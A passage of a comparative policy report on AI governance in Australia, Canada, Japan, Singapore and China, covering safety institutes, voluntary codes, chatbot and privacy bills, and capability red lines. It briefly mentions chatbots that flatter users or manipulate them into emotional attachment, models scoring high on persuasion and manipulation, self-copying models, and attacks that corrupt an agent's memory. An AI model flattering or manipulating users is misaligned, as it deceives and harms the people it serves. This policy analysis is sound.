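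The government argues that this approach is flexible and uses regulators' existing expertise. Regulators will keep dealing with harms in their own fields and report any gaps in the law to the new AI Safety Institute. Businesses often say they are unsure who is liable when they adopt AI, so the government promises to clarify how workplace, consumer, product liability and competition laws apply. It also says it "will not hesitate to intervene" if broader harms require more regulation.

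The plan refers companies that want more detail to the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which the government's National AI Centre published in October 2025. The guidance has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand the system's impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep people in control. These overlap substantially with the ten guardrails, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty unless it breaks a law in doing so. A separate voluntary guide recommends labels, watermarks or metadata for AI-generated content.

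The institute is the main part of the plan that concerns frontier models. The government set aside A$29.9 million (about US$19.5 million) to establish it in early 2026. It will study both "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms to people who encounter the finished system. It will test models, publish safety research, advise ministers and help regulators ensure that AI companies obey Australian law.

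The plan does not give the institute power to demand a model before release, set a capability threshold or delay a launch. If a developer refuses early access, the institute can test only what has been released to the public, when a warning may come too late. The budget is about a seventh of the estimated cost of renting chips for one training run at South Korea's threshold. Testing costs much less than training, so the institute could still do useful work with that money.

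According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, legal and academic critics of the decision warned that existing laws leave organisations exposed to new risks in high-stakes automated decisions, while supporters praised the focus on innovation and economic opportunity. MinterEllison says organisations will still have to deal with a complex patchwork of rules. This is awkward for a policy meant to spare companies overlapping duties, though South Korea's experience suggests that a single Act does not guarantee clarity either.

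In *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) reported in March that the institute was still recruiting staff. The government had also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. They cite the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who warned that without guardrails young people risked being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". The slow start matters more in Australia than it would in a country with binding duties on developers, because so much of Australia's plan for frontier models depends on the institute.

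### Canada's voluntary code

Canada published its *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems* in September 2023, as a parliamentary committee began studying Bill C-27. The government intended the code to guide companies until AIDA took effect. It applies to companies that sign it, including the Canadian developer Cohere.

The code covers generative AI systems with general-purpose capabilities, meaning systems that generate content and can do many kinds of tasks. Although its title includes the word "advanced", the code sets no threshold for training compute or dangerous ability.

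A signatory's responsibilities depend on its role and on whether the system is widely available. Developers should assess foreseeable harms (including malicious use), check their training data for bias, and test the system by trying to make it fail. Managers, the companies that run a system and control access to it, should monitor it for harmful uses and make clear that it is AI if people could mistake it for a human.

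The code adds measures for systems available to the public, because more users create more opportunities for misuse. Under the code, developers of these systems should get an outside audit before release, publish the system's capabilities and limitations, and provide a free way to detect content it has generated. Public availability is a sensible trigger for dangers that grow with the number of users, but it is less suitable for theft or loss of control, which can happen before release.

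The code's measures on malicious use would apply to the pathogen model, which none of AIDA's seven classes covered. But a developer can decline to sign the code, and AIDA lapsed without replacing it with binding duties.

### "AI for All"

In June 2026 the Government of Canada set out its new approach in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled *AI for All*. In it, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, promises to be candid about concerns over jobs, privacy and trust. The strategy rejects the idea that safety slows the country down: "Trust is not a brake on innovation". It cites a global study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems.

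The strategy warns that AI will make consequential decisions about hiring, lending, health care and public services. AIDA's classes would have covered most of these. But the strategy's main legislative promises are new privacy and online safety laws, and it does not propose a successor to AIDA. Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that the privacy bill came without standalone AI legislation.

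For frontier models, the government plans to spend C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute is to track emerging risks, conduct technical research and publish "transparent evaluations of AI models". The government also promises to work with frontier AI companies and other countries to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats. The strategy describes this as cooperation and does not say what happens if a company refuses.

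The strategy presents a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme as a way to help buyers find trustworthy products, and does not suggest that a product would need a certificate before sale. Certification could reward a careful company that wants to advertise its safety work, but a company with a dangerous model would have little reason to apply. The certificate's value would also depend on tests that the strategy does not describe.

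### The chatbot bill

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Most of the public debate has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill also creates duties for AI chatbots. McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, explain that a chatbot service under the bill is a publicly available AI system that:

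- holds human-like conversations online in natural language;
- can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user;
- generates responses that its developer or operator has not fully determined in advance.

The second condition is an ordinary capability that has little to do with how advanced a model is. Services that meet the definition have duties only if they are "regulated" services, and future regulations will largely determine which ones are.

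According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot service would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper calls this requirement "almost certainly a direct response" to the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia. The operator would also have to reduce the risk that its chatbot will pose as a human or a licensed professional, manipulate users into emotional attachment, or encourage suicide or violence.

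Operators would have to publish digital safety plans and submit them to a new Digital Safety Commission, which could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. An operator with C$10 billion in revenue could face a penalty of up to C$300 million, far above South Korea's maximum fine. Fines for the most serious offences could reach C$20 million or 5% of global revenue.

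The Government of Canada argues in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that voluntary action by companies has not kept pace with the scale, speed and severity of online harms. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he told a House of Commons committee that online hate has real consequences. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) quotes Miller as saying that if platforms can't meet a basic standard, "we have a hell of a problem as a society".

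Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to regulations and relies on a Commission that does not exist. A government MP replied that settling everything in the bill would take 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible. AIDA faced the same objection, and the government responded by listing classes of use in the act. It could likewise state in this bill which chatbots it intends to regulate, which would take far fewer than 1,500 pages.

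Some AI safety advocates support the bill but think it is too narrow. In rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AIGS Canada welcomes it and says its effectiveness will depend heavily on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wants the government to do more about chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler says the digital rights group OpenMedia told the committee that the Commission needs more independence.

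MPs debated the bill in October 2026 and sent it to the heritage committee, which began hearings in November. On 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. Miller says the government is open to changes, but it has a majority and can reject any of them.

### The privacy bill

Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June. The Government of Canada (2026) argues that the current private-sector privacy law is more than 25 years old and predates AI at scale, deepfakes and algorithmic decision-making. A company would take on the new duties by handling personal information, whatever software it uses.

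The bill's most relevant provisions concern automated decisions. According to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, organisations would have to disclose information about their automated systems and the criteria they use, and give people a way to challenge decisions. The Logic gives credit scores and mortgages as examples. This would partly fill one of the gaps AIDA was meant to close, because more people would learn that software had rejected them.

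Job applicants might benefit less than borrowers. Canada's current federal law generally covers private-sector employees and applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. Most private employers come under provincial law. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) describes the bill's scope as similar to that of the current law.

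Solomon says that any collection of Canadians' personal data will have to meet "very robust new standards", and the bill allows penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. According to Legal 500, the bill would move privacy oversight into the commission that Bill C-34 creates, which would have its own privacy commissioner. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* objects that this takes enforcement away from the independent Privacy Commissioner and gives it to a body that reports to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Critics of AIDA made much the same complaint about its enforcement.

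The Parliament of Canada's page on *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) lists second reading, the first main debate, as the bill's next stage after introduction. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 19 September that Parliament would decide in the autumn session whether to pass the bill.

### The three tasks in Australia and Canada

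The table shows how both countries' current rules apply to the model that writes advertisements, screens job applicants and could help someone make a pathogen. It leaves out the two Canadian bills because neither is in force.

| Task | Country | What applies now | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | Australia | Consumer law against misleading claims; voluntary guide to labelling | No general duty to label AI-generated advertisements |
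| Advertising copy | Canada | Consumer law against misleading claims; voluntary code on detecting AI output | No general duty to label AI-generated advertisements |
| Job screening | Australia | Discrimination, workplace and privacy law; voluntary guidance | No general duty to test the tool for bias before using it |
| Job screening | Canada | Human rights law; the federal directive binds only departments | No federal duty on private employers to assess the tool first |
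| Help with a pathogen | Australia | Criminal law for the person who misuses the model; possible testing by the institute | No duty on the developer to test for the ability or guard against it |
| Help with a pathogen | Canada | Criminal law for the person who misuses the model; voluntary code; possible testing by the institute | No binding duty on the developer to test for the ability or guard against it |

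Existing law deals well enough with the advertisements. A false claim about a product is unlawful whether a person or an AI wrote it, and an accurate advertisement does little harm if it is unlabelled. Bill C-34 would require large social media services, not the advertising agency, to label some synthetic content.

Job screening is a harder test for existing law. Discrimination is already illegal in both countries, so neither needs a new statute to ban it, but it is hard to detect. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used thousands of paired job postings to audit each model, which a single rejected applicant cannot do. The Australian plan says that employers should consult workers and be open about how they use algorithmic tools, whereas the 2024 guardrails would have required testing, records and a way to challenge the result.

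Disclosure rules fill part of this gap. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act to describe significant automated decisions in their privacy policies. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to disclose in job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants. Applicants who know about the software can ask questions about it, but neither rule requires employers to check the tool for bias.

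Both governments can gather information about the pathogen model, but no AI-specific rule lets them make the developer act on it. Australia's Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, and both countries' institutes can study dangerous abilities. If they found one, they could warn the developer, ministers and the public. To make the developer act, ministers would have to find a power in some other law or ask Parliament for a new one.

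Passing Bill C-34 would do little to change this. Its seven categories of harmful content include terrorism and incitement to violence, but laboratory instructions do not clearly fit any of them. A chatbot would have to interrupt a user who announced a plan to kill people, but a careful attacker would pose as a researcher and never trigger that duty. Someone who downloaded the model's weights and ran them privately would not be using a publicly available service.

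Most highly capable models come from other countries, as the Australian department noted in 2024. Australians and Canadians may therefore benefit from safeguards that developers adopt voluntarily or to comply with Californian or European law. But neither government can enforce those laws, and a developer could offer a version with weaker protection against biological misuse in Australia or Canada without breaking any AI-specific rule in either country.

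## The case for voluntary guidance: Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore give AI companies detailed advice but do not penalize them for ignoring it. Companies must still obey ordinary law, such as Japan's privacy and copyright statutes. Japan and Singapore rely mainly on this guidance, whereas Canada meant its voluntary code as a stopgap until AIDA took effect.

### Why advise instead of legislate

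The communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) jointly publish the main Japanese text, *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). The ministries argue that lawmaking lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. They also note that people look to AI to relieve the labour shortage in an ageing country. They therefore chose "soft law", which sets goals "without any legally binding force" and leaves companies to work out how to meet them.

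One advantage of voluntary guidance is that it can be updated quickly. The ministries published the guidelines in April 2024 and revised them in April 2025 and March 2026. A METI presentation from July 2025 describes one or two updates a year, with no fixed schedule. The 2026 edition added definitions of AI agents, which act autonomously towards a goal, and of physical AI, which acts on the world through machines.

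Singapore has moved faster. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026 and published a new version four months later, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies. The same month, it issued advice on a single product, OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched with limited security controls. IMDA warned companies not to use OpenClaw unmodified where it would handle sensitive data or payments, and a legislature could hardly have passed a statute about one product in that time.

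Japan's guidelines have a smaller speed advantage over a statute. They are revised yearly, which is not much quicker than in South Korea, where the Act and decree both changed within a year of taking effect.

Supporters also expect companies to cooperate more readily when they don't face fines. Companies know their own systems best, and one that expects punishment has a reason to hide its problems. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), the ministries sought opinions from about 100 experts in companies, research and consumer groups. Google, Tencent and the bank OCBC contributed case studies to Singapore's agent framework. These case studies show that companies will share methods they are proud of, but they are weaker evidence that companies will report their failures.

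The one threat the Japanese ministries mention is that a company may lose business if society considers its efforts inadequate. That could worry a bank with a reputation to protect, but it would have little effect on an unknown developer that publishes a model's weights.

The third argument concerns testing. A law can class a hiring tool as high-risk and require its maker to test it, but if each company invents its own test, nobody can compare the results. Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024 to work on this problem. The institute has published guides to evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), released a testing tool, and mapped the Japanese guidelines onto the main American framework for AI risk.

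Shared testing methods would be useful under any kind of rule, and a capability threshold could not work without them. However, a good test does not determine what a company must do if its model does badly. Under voluntary guidance, the company decides which results call for stronger safeguards.

### What Japan's AI Promotion Act asks

Japan has an AI statute, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act, which became law in June 2025 and took full effect in September. Most of it concerns research, shared computing facilities, education and a national plan. One aim stated in the Government of Japan's *Outline of the Act on Promotion* is to be the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

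Article 7 covers anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business. They should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. The Act has no list of risky uses and no threshold for training compute or capability, so a frontier developer and a restaurant with a booking chatbot have the same duty.

The government's main tools are guidelines and investigation. Article 13 requires it to write guidelines in line with international norms. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* dates the resulting guidelines on appropriate development and use to 19 December 2025, and the national AI plan to 23 December.

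Article 16 covers cases where someone develops or uses AI for a wrongful purpose, or in an inappropriate way, and this infringes people's rights or interests. The government analyses the case and considers what to do. It can then give the company guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". The Act sets no fines and gives the government no express power to order a company to change or withdraw a system.

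Chambers reads Article 16 as allowing the government to publicly name companies that violate their obligations, which would be the closest thing to a penalty under the Act. The article does not mention naming companies, although the government's outline lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice.

Suppose a hiring tool rejected qualified applicants because of their sex. Officials could study the case, advise the supplier and warn other employers, but the applicants would have to seek a remedy under other laws. With the model that could help someone make a pathogen, officials could act before anyone was harmed, because Article 16 also tells the government to follow trends in AI development and give advice based on what it learns. They could urge the developer to add safeguards before release. If the developer refused, it might be breaching its duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no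 penalty for that breach.

Japan's government has more detailed rules for its own purchases. Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* reports that on 12 June 2026 the government approved a revised guideline for buying and using generative AI. The guideline covers high-risk uses and the role of chief AI officers. Like Canada's directive, it does not regulate private developers.

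### Advice by role, with extra items for advanced systems

The business guidelines divide companies into AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. A provider builds AI into a product or service, and a business user uses it in its own work, so both are deployers. A company can have more than one role.

For a hiring tool, the developer should train the model on representative data, check it for unfair bias and explain its foreseeable risks and intended scope. The provider that turns it into a recruitment service should stay within that scope and check whether employers' circumstances differ from those the developer expected. The employer should follow the instructions, look out for bias in what it enters, have a person make a reasonable judgement when the output helps to evaluate someone, and offer a help desk.

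This advice covers the employer more clearly than South Korea's Act does, but the Japanese employer can ignore it.

How much each company should do depends on the likely impact and probability of harm in the field where people use the system. Use-based risk tiers follow the same reasoning, but the ministries set no tiers and list no high-risk fields, so companies assess the risk of their own uses.

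The guidelines add a second layer for "advanced AI systems", which they define as "the most advanced AI systems", including cutting-edge foundation models (large general-purpose models) and generative AI systems. The definition comes from the G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan launched in 2023. It is the closest Japanese equivalent to a rule for frontier models, but it compares systems with one another and sets no measurable threshold, so developers decide for themselves whether their systems are advanced enough.

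The March 2026 revision appears to have weakened this layer. A marked-up English translation shows that developers of advanced systems previously "should comply with" the Hiroshima code of conduct and are now "encouraged to refer to" it. At the same time, the ministries widened the audience for the Hiroshima Process's more general principles, which companies involved in any AI system should now follow. The translation is provisional, so the Japanese may differ slightly in meaning. Still, the change shows a drawback of guidance that is easy to revise, since officials can also loosen it quickly and without a vote in parliament.

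### The Hiroshima code and its reporting form

The Hiroshima code covers what models can do. On weapons, for example, developers should examine how their systems might "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors". The code also lists cyberattacks, the ability to control physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

The code also covers the period before release, which many use-based rules miss. Developers should test in secure environments at several points, particularly before deployment, and protect the model's weights from theft. Their public reports should include red-team results on the system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", a judgment that resembles the decision at the end of an if-then commitment.

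But the code sets no capability threshold and, unlike the Seoul commitments, does not call for developers to set their own. It calls for "appropriate" mitigation so that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks". Suppose two developers find that their models help novices equally well with a dangerous biology task. One blocks nearly all questions about viruses, and the other adds a warning message. Both could say they had followed the code, because it does not link any test result to a particular safeguard.

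The reporting form has the same gap. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it on the G7's behalf. OECD (2025) called it the first global framework for companies to report on their efforts to make AI safe when it launched that February. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's eleven actions and cover areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. A company can describe its capability thresholds in its answers, but it can complete the form without having any.

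The first responses, from 19 companies, appeared in April 2025, according to MIC's *Reporting Framework*. By March 2026 the total was 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did Japan's NTT and Fujitsu. The form attracted several of the leading frontier developers without legal compulsion, which is a point in favour of the voluntary approach.

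The answers mostly describe methods. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) examined 20 submissions covering risk management, transparency, content authentication and safety research, among other subjects. Summarising their analysis, OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how models behave. The answers can show that a company tests its models, but not whether two companies would both hold back models with the same dangerous ability.

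Participants told the organisers that reporting improved coordination between their teams, clarified internal communication and let them compare their work with international standards. These benefits are plausible, but the companies describing them all chose to take part. A developer that does little testing has less to gain from describing it in public, so the reports probably make the industry look better than it is.

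After the first year, the OECD revised the form to attract more companies. IT-Online reports that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, and that the new version covers companies that build and deploy AI, not only large model developers. The broader scope should produce more reports and make participation easier for small firms. It also moves the form further from its original focus on developers of the most advanced systems.

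### Singapore's three frameworks

Singapore has published a new framework for each wave of AI, each time changing which facts determine how careful a company should be.

Under the 2020 edition of the *Model AI Governance Framework*, a company chooses how closely people should supervise a decision that AI makes or supports, based on how likely the decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. An online shop can let software recommend products on its own, while a doctor should make the final decision on a diagnosis that software suggests. This approach is use-based but has no list of uses, much like the principles that Australia considered in 2024.

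The 2024 framework for generative AI focuses more on the model itself, including how developers train, test and describe it. It also comes closest to a capability trigger. It suggests that governments will need more information about advanced models with implications for national security or society, and although it defines no risk thresholds itself, it allows for policymakers to set thresholds above which extra oversight would apply.

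The 2026 framework covers agents, which can take actions such as updating a database or making a payment. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes it as building on the 2020 framework. The May and June version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists factors that affect the severity and likelihood of a failure.

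| Framework | What determines how careful a company should be | Role of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, AI in general | Likelihood and severity of harm from a decision | None of its own |
| 2024, generative AI | Several aspects of the model and its use | Possible future thresholds for advanced models, none set |
| 2026, AI agents | The use, access to data and outside systems, permitted actions, reversibility, autonomy and complexity | None of its own; "capabilities" means what the agent has permission and tools to do |

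In the last entry, IMDA bases an agent's risk partly on "the scope of actions the agent can take". This scope depends on which tools the agent has and what it may do with them, so it differs from a capability trigger, even though IMDA calls it the agent's "action-space" and gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for it. An employer can narrow the scope in minutes by removing the agent's access to the payroll system, but it cannot remove the model's knowledge of virology.

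One passage does connect a safeguard to ability in the ordinary sense. IMDA wants companies to adapt human supervision because automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, is "a bigger concern with increasingly capable agents". IMDA says they should require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly audit whether the approvers are still paying attention. It does not specify how capable an agent must be before these measures are necessary, and it is concerned about mistakes that a supervisor might miss, not about agents helping an attacker.

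A case study from Dayos, a Singapore software company, shows how the approach works. Dayos used an agent to handle its employees' IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

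The same model can do all three kinds of work, so a rule based on the model's ability would treat them alike. Grading by action separates them and can also make distinctions that a list of uses would miss. Canada's employment class, for example, would have covered both an agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter and one that rejects them by email. Under IMDA's factors, the second is riskier because it contacts people outside the company and nobody can unsend its messages.

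The pathogen model shows the limit of this method. If it is a chatbot that can only answer questions, it can't change a database, make a payment or contact anyone, so it would look fairly safe on most of IMDA's factors. The danger comes from what a user does with the answer. IMDA does tell companies to plan for attackers, but its examples are attacks on the agent itself, such as corrupting its memory or misusing its tools.

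Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that lets an agent make unlawful hiring decisions can't escape liability by saying it followed the framework. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's note, describes Singapore's general approach as setting guardrails while leaving space for innovation.

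### What the testing guides look for

Both governments put great weight on testing, but their testing guides mostly lack the capability thresholds that are also missing from their other documents. The Japanese institute's evaluation guide treats information useful for terrorism or crime as one kind of harmful output, in a list that also includes fairness, privacy and security. A tester following it would check whether a system gives out dangerous information, but would not measure how much the underlying model could help an attacker who got past its filters.

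Singapore's guide to testing applications built on language models likewise concentrates on problems such as false answers, undesirable content and leaked data. For agents, IMDA recommends testing whether they complete tasks accurately, follow policies and use their tools correctly. An earlier Singaporean catalogue of available evaluations, from October 2023, had a separate heading for extreme risks, which included dangerous capabilities such as offensive cyber skills and weapons acquisition, but no safeguard depended on the results.

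This emphasis suits the guides' readers. Most companies in either country buy or adapt models that others have trained, and a hospital or bank needs to know whether its own system works safely. It lacks the expertise to test a model for weapons skills and has little reason to do so. Developers do have a reason, and the Hiroshima code is more relevant to them than either country's application tests.

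### The three tasks under voluntary guidance

The table shows how Japan's and Singapore's AI guidance applies to the model that writes advertisements, screens job applicants and could help someone make a pathogen. It leaves out either country's general laws.

| Task | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | Light measures in proportion to the risk; disclosure that AI is in use | Little supervision, because mistakes are usually minor and easy to correct |
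| Job screening | Bias checks by each company in the chain; human judgement by the employer | Closer supervision, especially if an agent rejects applicants itself |
| Help with a pathogen | The Hiroshima code calls for testing and mitigation, but developers are only encouraged to refer to it | Possible extra oversight of advanced models under the 2024 framework, with no threshold set |

Guidance is most likely to succeed with the first two tasks. An employer that buys a hiring tool may not know how to check it for bias, and practical instructions could help more than a statute that merely requires it to manage risks. The employer also has an incentive to follow the instructions, because doing so protects it from complaints and bad publicity.

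With the pathogen model, a developer may instead profit from weaker safeguards, because strong ones cost money and customers may prefer a competitor with weaker filters. A developer that already intends to be careful can use the Hiroshima code as a checklist, but the code doesn't stop a less careful rival from winning its customers.

Supporters can reply that guidance need not be permanent. Singapore has signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. Japan's AI Promotion Act requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and other changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary. But the Act sets no date for that review and names no event, such as a model passing a particular test, that would require the government to replace advice with binding duties.

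## Grading by several factors: China, India and Vietnam

A list of uses can leave out a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a capability threshold leaves out biased job screening, and a compute threshold can leave out a small model with dangerous abilities. Some officials and researchers therefore want to grade risk by several factors, such as where people use a system, what it can do and how many people it reaches.

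China, India and Vietnam have all endorsed some form of grading, but none makes a company's duties depend directly on a combined grade. The binding rules in China and Vietnam depend on simpler facts, and India's guidelines are voluntary.

### How to combine the factors

It is easier to agree on the factors than on how to combine them. In the invented example below, a regulator scores three systems from 0 to 4 on each of three scales.

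| System | Setting | Dangerous ability | Scale | Total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-screening tool | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Advertising tool with millions of users | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Model that could help with a pathogen, with few users | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If the regulator adds up the scores, the pathogen model ranks below the advertising tool, because its low scores for setting and scale offset its high score for ability. If the regulator uses only the highest score, all three systems get the top grade, including the advertising tool, which needs little supervision. A rule that required high scores on every factor would cover none of them. South Korea's Article 32 similarly applies only to systems that meet all its conditions.

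Keeping the scales separate, each with its own duties, would make more sense. A high score for setting could require bias tests and human review, while a high score for ability could require secure weights and safeguards against misuse. South Korea's Act partly does this with its separate tracks for high-impact and high-performance AI.

Any such scheme still has to measure ability, so the disputes over testing apply to it too. Its results are also harder to predict than those of a single trigger. A company can estimate its training compute or look up a use on a list, but two officials might reasonably disagree about whether a system's likely effects should score a 2 or a 3.

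### What triggers duties in China

China's main rules for generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, date from July 2023. In AGORA's translation, their aims include protecting national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals and organisations. They apply when a company offers AI-generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. They do not cover research and development, or business applications that do not directly serve the public.

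Article 17 places further duties on providers of public-facing services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could sway what people think or organise them to act. These providers must apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for a security assessment (Library of Congress, 2023). They must also file details of their algorithms under an earlier set of rules. An April 2023 draft would have required the assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public, so the final version is considerably narrower.

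The word "capabilities" in Article 17 refers to a service's power to sway opinion, which depends heavily on its audience. Readers could mistake this for a capability trigger, but a modest chatbot with a large following could qualify while a far more capable model that only chemists use might not. The article does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

Even so, the rule probably reaches many frontier models, because their developers usually want to sell them to the public as chatbots. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* describes a filing process that developers of large models must complete before offering products. This gives officials a chance to examine a model before its public launch, which neither Australia nor Canada has guaranteed its own officials. But the measures do not cover purely internal use, and may not cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Canada's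 bill had the same two gaps.

### China's unfinished grading system

The 2023 measures also called for a more graduated approach. Article 16 directs the authorities to develop rules "based on classification and grading" for different industries and fields, according to a translation in the legal database CYRILLA. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, took up the idea in two framework documents.

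The 2024 version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, matches control measures to types of risk. LexisNexis reports a proposal to grade systems by their features, functions and settings, and to test them according to risk. Another proposal would require companies to register a system if its "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a threshold or if they used it in specific industries. Registration could therefore cover both a powerful general-purpose model and a weaker system in a sensitive industry. The proposal did not give a figure for the threshold.

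Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, credits it with "graded approaches to different levels of risk" and a way to update countermeasures as risks change. The grading appears to combine the application setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. If so, a diagnostic system could move up a grade because it became more autonomous or more hospitals adopted it, even if its purpose stayed the same.

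*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the framework's new version makes detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. These could cover the period before release, which the 2023 measures leave out.

The grades currently create no legal duties, however, so a company does not break the law merely by putting its own system in the wrong grade. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 2.0 as a technical document that is still "exploring risk grading methods". A regulator could later write the grades into a binding standard or use them informally when it assesses a service.

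A statute might eventually add the missing duties. In *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, promised on 3 November to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important areas of application, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The plan covers both the inputs to AI models and their uses, but Wang did not name a capability threshold or explain how the parts would fit together.

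China has no national AI statute, and the government has not published a draft of the promised one. In March, the justice minister, He Rong, said only that the government would speed up its research on AI legislation. The available drafts are by academics. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) summarises one that gives special attention to "critical AI", and Caixin covered another from Zhejiang University in October 2026. These proposals may influence the eventual bill, but they don't show what the government has decided.

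### Red lines from a Chinese laboratory

The clearest Chinese capability thresholds come from outside the government's rules. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They intended it as an example for developers of general-purpose models.

The idea of two lines comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which presents them as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. A red line marks an unacceptable danger, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is getting close to one. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter checks and safety measures. The two lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones.

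According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer following the July framework should add protection and oversight before continuing when its model approaches a yellow line. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or public release. This is close to an if-then commitment, although developers that have not adopted the framework have not made it.

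One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework suggests testing for this ability with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks in biology. Both are computer-based and give only weak evidence of success in a laboratory, so a high score is a better reason for a yellow warning than for a red one.

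The laboratory also tried the method on existing models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research and development. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, a category OpenAI had dropped from its own framework three months earlier. The results are reassuring only about models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's.

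In November 2026 Concordia AI joined the developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, to write a framework for models with published weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments. A framework is particularly useful for these models because their developers have to make the important decisions before release.

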